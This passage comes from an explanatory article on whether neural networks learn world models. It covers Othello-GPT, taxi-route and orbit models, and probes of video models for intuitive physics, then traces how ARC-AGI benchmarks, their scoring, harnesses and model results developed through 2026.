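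Othello-GPT therefore has an internal map of the board and uses it to choose moves. However, the board has only 64 squares, and 20 million random games cover a great variety of positions, while most of the real world is more complex and less well covered by training data.

### Directions without a street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal moves is a poor test of whether a generative model has a world model. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. Almost every column is open for almost the whole game, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time without any information about the board.

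"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" introduced stricter tests using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence described a taxi ride by its start, its destination and a series of turns such as N or SW. Separate models were trained on shortest routes, on shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks. In every case, nearly 100 percent of the model's predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe could find the taxi's current intersection at least 91 percent of the time.

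One test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, so any series of turns that is legal after one is legal after the other. The researchers checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both routes, counting a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1 percent. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

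The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions for 6,400 trips. Their software used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the software drew a map much closer to the real one, so the number of errors alone can't explain the false streets in the model's map.

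The last test sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if the driver had met a detour, but always left the destination reachable. The table shows how often the whole route was valid at each replacement rate.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Parameters | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.12 billion | 89 million | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
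| Shortest, altered street lengths | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The second model had 14 times as much data as the first and 17 times as many parameters, but was no better at handling detours. Training on random walks made a large difference, probably because they include odd turns that a shortest route never contains. This suggests that varied data matters more for learning a usable map than the amount of data or the size of the model.

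Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two Othello models. The one trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. But there were almost 200 times as many random games as championship games, so the difference could be due to the variety of the games, their number, or both.

### The map inside the taxi model

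In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion about its map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90 percent accuracy, whether the taxi was there.

They then tested whether the model also represents the streets. They inserted the activity pattern for one intersection, gave the model a turn to take, and looked at which intersection's pattern grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 percent of streets and in the top five for 93 percent. They also changed the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to its destination and checked whether the model chose the turn that would complete the trip from there. It did for 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, though they counted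 an intersection as a success if this worked in at least one trip.

The model also represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed that information, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to interference. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, so noise from another intersection can exceed a weak signal for the correct one. The signal is especially weak late in a long trip that is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of the test used to draw the map. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the noise made illegal turns much less likely.

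They also repeated the test with pairs of routes to the same intersection. In all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the model represented the correct intersection after both routes. The failures came from long and unusual continuations, so the low score did not mean that the model had represented its location incorrectly.

Both studies are consistent with the model giving drivers bad directions after enough detours. But the reply shows that a badly drawn map doesn't prove that the model's internal map is bad, because errors in tracking position can produce the same drawing. The reply concerns the model trained on random walks, which had always done best, and provides much less evidence about the shortest-route models that failed after a few detours.

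### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

Planetary motion is a harder test, because a model can predict planets' positions without representing the force that moves them. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

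They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. They reasoned that a model which had already learned Newton's mechanics should pick this up from a few examples. When they gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, its other predictions were poor.

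To find out what rule the model was following, the researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, in which software searches for a formula that fits the predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The software did find Newton's law when it used predictions from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

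The strange formulas don't show that the network contains those laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, even when it is fitting errors. The comparison model also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so positions alone reveal little about the size of the force. But positions do give the distance, and the model didn't use that consistently either.

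Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a small sample, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. When they instead fine-tuned a model to predict the board, many of its incorrect predictions allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They conclude that models often recover just "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

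The taxi model shows a related pattern, in which intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar representations. Training a network to predict the next move gives it little reason to distinguish situations that allow the same moves, although it may give some reason, because they can lead to different moves later.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the model failed on orbits. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model started training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned only a rough map of space (R² of 0.86), so it could not have calculated distances precisely.

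More data improved the map, but finer bins made it harder to learn. In a simpler experiment with wave motions, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped much less as the total approached 100 million tokens, and widening the network barely helped.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise to the positions during training so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors. With these changes, the model produced accurate orbits, but its internal representation depended on how many earlier positions it received.

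With 100 positions, the model represented the shape of the ellipse. Linear probes recovered quantities such as the ellipse's length and width almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law gives the next one approximately as

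$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where the sun, of mass *M*, is at the origin and Δ*t* is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the planet's previous movement, and the last adds the pull of the sun. This is the method that worked for the falling ball, except that gravity now changes with distance. A network with only two positions can't fit a whole ellipse to the past, so it has to compute the pull.

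The network that fitted ellipses still made more accurate predictions, because using many positions reduces the effect of noise. This is a problem for the argument that lower loss leads a model to the underlying law, since on this data the network with the lower loss used Kepler's description rather than Newton's. Both are real regularities, but Newton's law also covers cases that no single ellipse can describe, such as a spacecraft passing a planet.

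Liu and colleagues speculate that the network that computes forces will cope better with unfamiliar situations. They also chose the restriction to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. A scientist studying an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose.

### Predicting pixels or abstract features

The best-known test of LeCun's claim that the training objective matters more than scale used video. V-JEPA, a model from his group at Meta, hides part of a video and predicts an abstract representation of the missing part instead of its pixels. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a method psychologists use with babies. Babies tend to look longer at an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out.

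The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. The model predicted the representation of the next frames, and they measured its "surprise" as the distance between that prediction and the representation of the actual frames. They counted a pair as correct if the impossible video produced more surprise. V-JEPA got 98 percent of pairs right in IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes, and 66 and 62 percent in two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel. Guessing would give 50 percent. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

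V-JEPA did best at detecting that objects had vanished or changed shape. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions, or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. On gravity, it beat an untrained network in GRASP but not in InfLevel. The researchers chose the number of earlier frames that gave each model its best score on each property, so all the results are somewhat inflated.

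Scale had a smaller effect than the difference between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2. A version of V-JEPA with 115 million parameters beat chance, as did one trained on only 128 hours of video, and training on about 1,300 hours gave high scores. But the two models also differ in their training data, and Garrido and colleagues say their results don't rule out that pixel prediction could work.

The surprise test may also suit V-JEPA better than models that predict pixels. If a small ball disappears, only a few pixels change, and ordinary errors in the background can hide the difference. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) notes that the two kinds of training produce errors on different scales.

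Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, avoided this problem by training probes on the models' internal activity. They used two newer tests. *IntPhys 2* (2025) has photorealistic scenes with shadows and moving cameras, and MVP consists of pairs of similar videos that require opposite answers. These are the results for the best layer of each model, using probes that can compare different moments in a video:

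| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys 2 | MVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Abstract features | 64.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Abstract features | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Abstract features | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | Pixels | 73.9% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Pixels | 58.8% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | Videos, by removing noise | 48.4% | 83.0% |

In IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible videos get higher scores than both impossible ones, which happens by chance about 17 percent of the time. In MVP, both answers must be right, so guessing scores about 25 percent. V-JEPA's large advantage over pixel prediction disappeared, and the newer versions of both families did no better than the older ones. The IntPhys 2 results are noisy, since V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs.

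Punzo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark and the type of probe affect the result more than the training objective or model size does. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that predicting abstract features can teach some intuitive physics without enormous scale, but weak evidence that predicting pixels can't.

### What video generators represent

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, asked whether generators that produce impossible videos might still represent the difference between possible and impossible events. To get the internal activity a generator would have when producing a particular real or simulated clip, they ran the generation process backwards, from the finished clip to noise, in 100 steps.

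The researchers recorded the internal activity of three generators, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, and trained linear probes on it to recognise impossible clips. They used 60 percent of the clips for training and the rest for testing. Each probe judged clips one at a time, which is harder than picking the impossible one from a pair. Probes on WAN-1.3B averaged 81 percent accuracy across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71 percent for a version of V-JEPA 2. A probe on the compressed video that the generators receive as input was right only 50 percent of the time, so the generators had made the information much easier for a probe to read.

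Probes also recovered numerical values from all three generators. For simulated clips of a thrown ball, they predicted the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting speed with an R² between 0.88 and 0.99.

These results seem to conflict with LTX-Video's low scores in the previous table. But when Punzo and colleagues used linear probes instead, LTX-Video ranked first of the six models on MVP and second on IntPhys 2. Generators may represent this information in a simple form but contain less of the timing detail that a more complex probe can use.

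It is much less certain whether the generators use this information. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of layers at a time during generation, then used their probes to judge whether the videos became less plausible. Noise in early blocks often had the largest effect, while the probes worked best on later blocks. Noise can disrupt everything a block does, and the probes are not an independent measure of whether a video is physically plausible. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, changing one disc in the model's internal representation of the board shifted its predictions to moves that were legal on the altered board. Esmati and colleagues accept that their results are mainly correlational and don't show that the generators represent physical laws.

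*LikePhys* (2025) describes a test that needs no probe. The test adds noise to matched clips of possible and impossible events and compares how well the generator can remove it. A lower error on the possible clip suggests that the generator assigns it a higher likelihood. This test is closer to video generation than probing is, but ranking two finished clips is still easier than producing the right motion from the start.

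### When the output and the internal state disagree

Khanbayov and Kurban found that a larger version of CogVideoX made objects fall at the wrong rate, whatever gravity the prompt specified. Esmati and colleagues could nevertheless infer physical plausibility from CogVideoX-2B's internal activity. These findings are compatible because a network can detect that a ball has vanished without being able to calculate where a falling ball should be in every frame. Nobody in these studies compared a generator's output with its internal activity on the same event, so the title's claim that such models "know more than they show" goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

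The generators contain some physical knowledge, if that means only that researchers can extract the information with a probe. Developers could use such a probe to filter videos. If half of a generator's videos are plausible and the probe classifies 81 percent of both plausible and implausible videos correctly, then 81 percent of the videos it accepts will be plausible. The probe might do worse in practice, because its training clips came from benchmarks and not from the generator's own mistakes.

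Othello-GPT and the taxi model contain knowledge in a fuller sense, because changing their internal representations changes their behavior. On this view, the taxi model makes illegal turns because it doesn't use its map reliably, much as language models couldn't recall some stored facts when asked directly.

A model that has learned a physical law should also be able to answer new questions with it, such as what force acts on a planet or how an orbit would change around a heavier sun. The original orbit model predicted positions almost perfectly but failed the question about force. A model can therefore represent the current situation without having learned a law that explains how that situation changes.

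An engineer who wants to know where a car will stop on ice can't directly use information that never reaches the video. But that information may make the generator easier to correct, which could help explain why pretrained generators learned the swinging lamp's motion from a few thousand clips. Nobody has yet traced their improvement to particular representations inside the network.

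## What does ARC test, and how did AI systems come to solve it?

Vafa and colleagues' orbit model had millions of examples from which to find a single law. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed a test in which the solver sees only a few examples of a rule and must then apply it. He published it as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now maintains three versions, ARC-AGI-1, -2 and -3 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and runs a yearly competition.

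### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or with rules they write by hand. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting factors, his definition is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \text{average over tasks of}\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

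Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, experience is the data it gets on the task, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test cases differ from that data. If two players start with the same knowledge, and one masters a new card game after 10 rounds while the other needs 10 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, although they end up equally good. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) points out that a brute-force search with unlimited resources could solve any task without any intelligence.

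Chollet expresses these quantities as lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly, so ARC serves as a practical substitute. It gives every solver the same few examples of each rule and limits the prior knowledge that the rules require, but it can't limit what a system has learned beforehand. A model that has practised on a million similar puzzles may get the same score as one that has seen very few, even though it ranks lower under Chollet's definition.

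The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which nearly all people share. It includes counting, simple geometry such as symmetry, and the ideas that objects hold together and move as units and that some things pursue goals. No puzzle requires language or facts about the world, so knowing birthdays or the years museums opened doesn't help a model on ARC. The model has to infer regularities, and it gets only a handful of examples of each rule because no two puzzles have the same one.

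### One puzzle, worked through

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or -2 has a test grid and usually two to six example pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to the test grid and get every square right. Random guessing would almost never work, since there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a 10-by-10 grid with ten colours.

Suppose the first grid in each pair shows blue vertical bars on a black background, and one of the bars turns red in the second grid.

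| Grid | Heights of the bars, left to right | Bar that turns red |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 3, 1 | 3 |
| Second pair | 2, 4, 3 | 4 |
| Test | 5, 2, 6, 4 | ? |

At least three rules fit the first pair: turn the leftmost bar red, turn the tallest bar red, or turn every bar at least three squares high red. The second pair excludes the first rule because the leftmost bar stays blue, and the third because a bar three squares high stays blue. Of these rules, only the tallest-bar rule fits both pairs, so the solver should colour the bar of height 6 red. The other rules would have coloured the bar of height 5, or three bars. Case and Danger give a median time of 2.3 minutes for a person's attempt at a real puzzle.

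ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, is harder for machines. Its designers removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, calibrated the difficulty by testing people, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. In the example, the tallest bar might turn red if there is a green square in the corner, and the shortest bar if the square is yellow. The solver then has to work out what the corner square means as well as how height matters.

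Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts, according to a launch statement by the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, quoted in Willison (2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, adds that the puzzles require no prior training. Different people may have solved different puzzles, so a score below 100 percent can still be better than a typical person's.

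### Games scored by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. At each step, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nothing identifies the objects, the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

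Scoring depends on how many actions this takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the method used at launch. For each level that a model completes, the score is

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions the model used}}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the reward for playing very efficiently. The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 40 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 200 gets 1 percent. The foundation then combines the levels in a weighted average.

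Different performances can therefore produce the same total score. A model would get 62.7 percent if it finished every level with about 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on levels carrying 62.7 percent of the weight and failed the rest. This scoring is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles is, because exploratory actions are a form of experience, and a model that needs more of them scores lower. But it doesn't account for anything the model learned before the game.

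### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 scored 0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. GPT-4o was much better than GPT-3 at most other tasks, but four years of progress in pretraining had barely improved performance on these puzzles.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the foundation's cost limit of $10,000. A version that used 172 times as much computation scored 87.5 percent. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, which allows a model to propose a rule, test it against the examples, and try another if it doesn't fit one of them.

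Using 172 times as much computation cut o3's wrong answers from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. That is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling raised the score by an average of 1.6 percentage points. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles. The foundation publishes them for that purpose, but some of the jump may come from practice with the format.

Competition entrants had also made large gains in 2024, with far less computation. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during that year's contest. Entrants in a parallel contest could use the largest commercial models and 1,000 times as much computation, but their scores stayed close to those in the main contest.

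### Searching and training on a single puzzle

The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-2*, credits the 2024 gains particularly to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle while solving it. One form is test-time training, which usually works like this:

1. The system hides the answer to one of the example pairs and treats that pair as a practice question.
2. It creates variants of the puzzle by rotating, reflecting or recolouring all the grids in the same way.
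3. It trains on these variants for a short time, which changes the model's weights.
4. It answers the real test grid, then usually restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

A puzzle with three example pairs provides three practice questions. Eight rotations and reflections, combined with ten recolourings, turn these into 240. The rule is just as rare as before, but the model sees it many more times, much as Yang and colleagues' rewritten passages let a model see the same facts more often.

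The other form of test-time adaptation is search. ARC Prize (2025) identifies "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves an earlier attempt, as the main development of 2025. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes one that uses xAI's Grok-4. The model first writes 30 candidate rules in English, and the system checks them against the example pairs. If no rule fits every pair, the model revises the best five separately. If that also fails, it receives the five best attempts together and writes five more, for a maximum of 40 candidates.

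In the puzzle with the bars, the model might first write "colour the leftmost bar red". This rule works on the first pair but fails on the second, so the model has reason to try another feature of the bar, such as its height.

Search and long reasoning both benefit from being able to check a rule against the examples and try another if it fails. A model has no such way to check a guess about an arbitrary fact. DeepSeek-V3 could have proposed all 365 possible dates for Adam Kalai's birthday without finding any reason to prefer one.

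### What the jump says about scaling

The rise from 0 to 5 percent is strong evidence against the claim that enlarging a model and its training data is enough. The next 70 points came with a change of method, during a period when, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed.

But pretraining may have mattered more than the 5 percent suggests, because search can turn a small chance of success into a large one. Suppose a model's candidate rules are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of 40 is right is

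$$1 - (1-p)^{40}$$

If each candidate has a probability *p* of 0.1 percent of being correct, the chance that at least one of 40 independent candidates is correct is about 4 percent. If *p* is 5 percent, that chance is about 87 percent. A larger model that raised *p* from 0.1 to 5 percent would still look nearly useless with only one attempt, but it would be a good basis for search. The actual benefit is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its candidates are not independent.

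The results also support the broader claim that performance keeps improving when developers add computation of some kind. This is weaker than the claim that scaling pretraining teaches a model to reason, and the improvement can require much more computation, 172 times as much in o3's case.

ARC-AGI-2 reset the scores. At its launch, language models without extended reasoning got 0 percent and reasoning systems got single-digit percentages. Kamradt said it exposed "capability gaps that do not spontaneously emerge from 'scaling up'". These are some of the later results:

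| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best reasoning models | about 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

NVARC spent about $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle. The 2026 scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists the leading models at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tests commercial models on semi-private puzzles, which it doesn't publish but must send to the companies' servers. Competition entries run offline on a fully private set, so their scores are not exactly comparable with those of commercial models.

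In March 2026, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues published a survey of 82 approaches to ARC. They found that every type of method, whether neural, symbolic or mixed, scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they saw this as a sign of fundamental limitations. By July, the gap had nearly closed for the best models.

This later progress doesn't show that Kamradt was wrong about scaling. The models of 2026 differ from those of 2025 in pretraining, post-training and use of test-time computation, and developers publish too little for others to separate the effects. Developers also had more than a year to prepare for a known format.

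### The same model with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 briefly restored the gap between people and machines. The best model scored about 0.5 percent at its launch in March 2026, while people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent.

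OpenAI suspected that the low scores were partly due to the harness. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes how OpenAI's researchers reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that the company's products use. With "retained reasoning", the model keeps its chain of thought from one action to the next. The official harness had discarded this reasoning after every action. A player in that position might work out that a blue tile opens a door, step on the tile, and then have to work out again why it did so. With "compaction", the software summarises old material when the conversation gets too long, instead of cutting it off.

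On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. Some coverage compared this score with the 30.2 percent that Claude Opus 5 had just scored on the semi-private games. That comparison favours OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones even in the official harness.

Chollet accepted part of the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. He accepts that companies may use different settings, provided they report the settings and the cost.

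The foundation therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses when OpenAI released it in September 2026. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each full run to the nearest $100:

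| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning made runs in the standard harness cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. In the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. For this model, keeping track of earlier moves evidently mattered more than thinking longer before each move.

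Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 percent with the same weights, so the 37-point difference can't be evidence for scaling. The increase from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7 percent is better evidence of a change in the model itself, since both scores come from the standard harness. News reports often compared 7.8 with 99.9 percent, which combines the effects of changing the model and changing the harness.

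Which harness is fairer depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A person remembers the previous moves of a game without any special arrangement, so the adapter gives the model something closer to human conditions. The standard harness makes comparisons between companies easier and tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. It also still separates the leading models, whereas the adapter puts all of them close to 100 percent:

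| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the autumn figures for the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan. The foundation's *Results* page lists 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2 without labeling the harness. This is almost certainly an adapter score, because the model scored 81.2 percent in the standard harness.

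Anthropic has not explained how Opus 5 got its score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted data and reinforcement learning a plausible explanation, because Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public. Improvements within a single harness may therefore come from practice on similar games as well as from a larger or generally more capable model.

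### Harnesses built for the games

Chollet's rule excludes systems such as Schema, which Zeng and colleagues designed for ARC-AGI-3. Schema has a model identify which parts of the grid are objects, then write the game's rules as a program. It compares the program's predictions with what has happened so far, has the model correct any errors, and uses the program to plan moves without using up actions in the real game.

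With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99 percent on the public games in July 2026. At the time, no model alone had passed about 30 percent on the semi-private games. ARC Prize has not verified Schema's result. Zeng and colleagues used the second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 percent and kept the better score, which raises the total somewhat. Still, the models evidently had most of the abilities the games require, even though they could not yet use them unaided. Some of the credit belongs to the designers, who told the models to play like physicists.

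More elaborate harnesses are not always better. In June 2026 the research group Tufa Labs led the first stage of that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with The Duck, which runs Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The Duck turns the game into Python variables, and the model plays by writing and running code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images, and found that hand-built tools made performance worse. This is some of the more direct evidence that general improvements in models matter on ARC, although it rests on one team's account.

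The foundation released the final competition results on 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03 percent. Three other teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, ahead of Fields Model.

All the winning systems are open source and run offline, and the competition has tightly limited their computation. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Solving more than 90 percent of ARC-AGI-2 therefore no longer requires a large commercial model or expensive computation during the test. It may still depend indirectly on large-scale training, since entrants can start from open models that others paid to train.

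On ARC-AGI-3, the winning entry scored higher than Astra had in the standard harness three months earlier. But the competition used different games, and entrants could build harnesses for that one benchmark. Faisal also describes the first-prize paper, in which Alexis Fox and colleagues give a model the complete record of what it saw and did and let it search that record with code. Their method more thoroughly addresses the problem that OpenAI identified in July.

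### Very small solvers

Some systems have done surprisingly well on ARC without any pretraining on text. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which won the foundation's first prize for a paper in 2025, introduced a tiny recursive model with about 7 million parameters. The model drafts an answer and revises it many times by feeding each draft back into itself, so it does more computation with the same few weights.

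Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got about the same scores with an ordinary small transformer. He trained it from scratch on the public training puzzles and on the example pairs of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network learned a separate set of numbers for each puzzle and used them to identify which puzzle's rule to apply. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2's.

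GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many parameters as the tiny recursive model but scored zero on ARC-AGI-1. Knowledge of the world evidently can't make up for a lack of practice and adaptation on these puzzles. But the small networks' scores fell more than most systems' when the puzzles combined several rules. Vakde's score fell by a factor of six between the two versions, while Vahdati and colleagues found drops by a factor of two to three.

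Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, close to the 37.6 percent that Claude Opus 4.5 scored a year earlier. If Li's rough estimate of 890 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 is right, that model has nearly 12,000 times as many as the small one. A model trained from scratch has no knowledge from web text, but it may have practiced on many artificial puzzles.

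Case and Danger went further and used no neural network. Their program AlexNot searches for the rule that gives the shortest description of a puzzle's examples, the same compression idea that Sutskever applied to language models. Writing out two 10-by-10 grids in ten colours takes about 660 bits. A rule such as "colour the tallest bar red" might take 40 bits and reproduce both grids exactly from their first halves. If a rule gets some squares wrong, the description is longer because it must also list the corrections.

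AlexNot finds such rules through evolutionary search. It changes and combines candidate programs, keeps the better ones, and uses hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge to decide what to try. It solved 13.33 percent of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The third-place entry in the 2025 competition scored 12.6 percent on the private set and cost about $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much.

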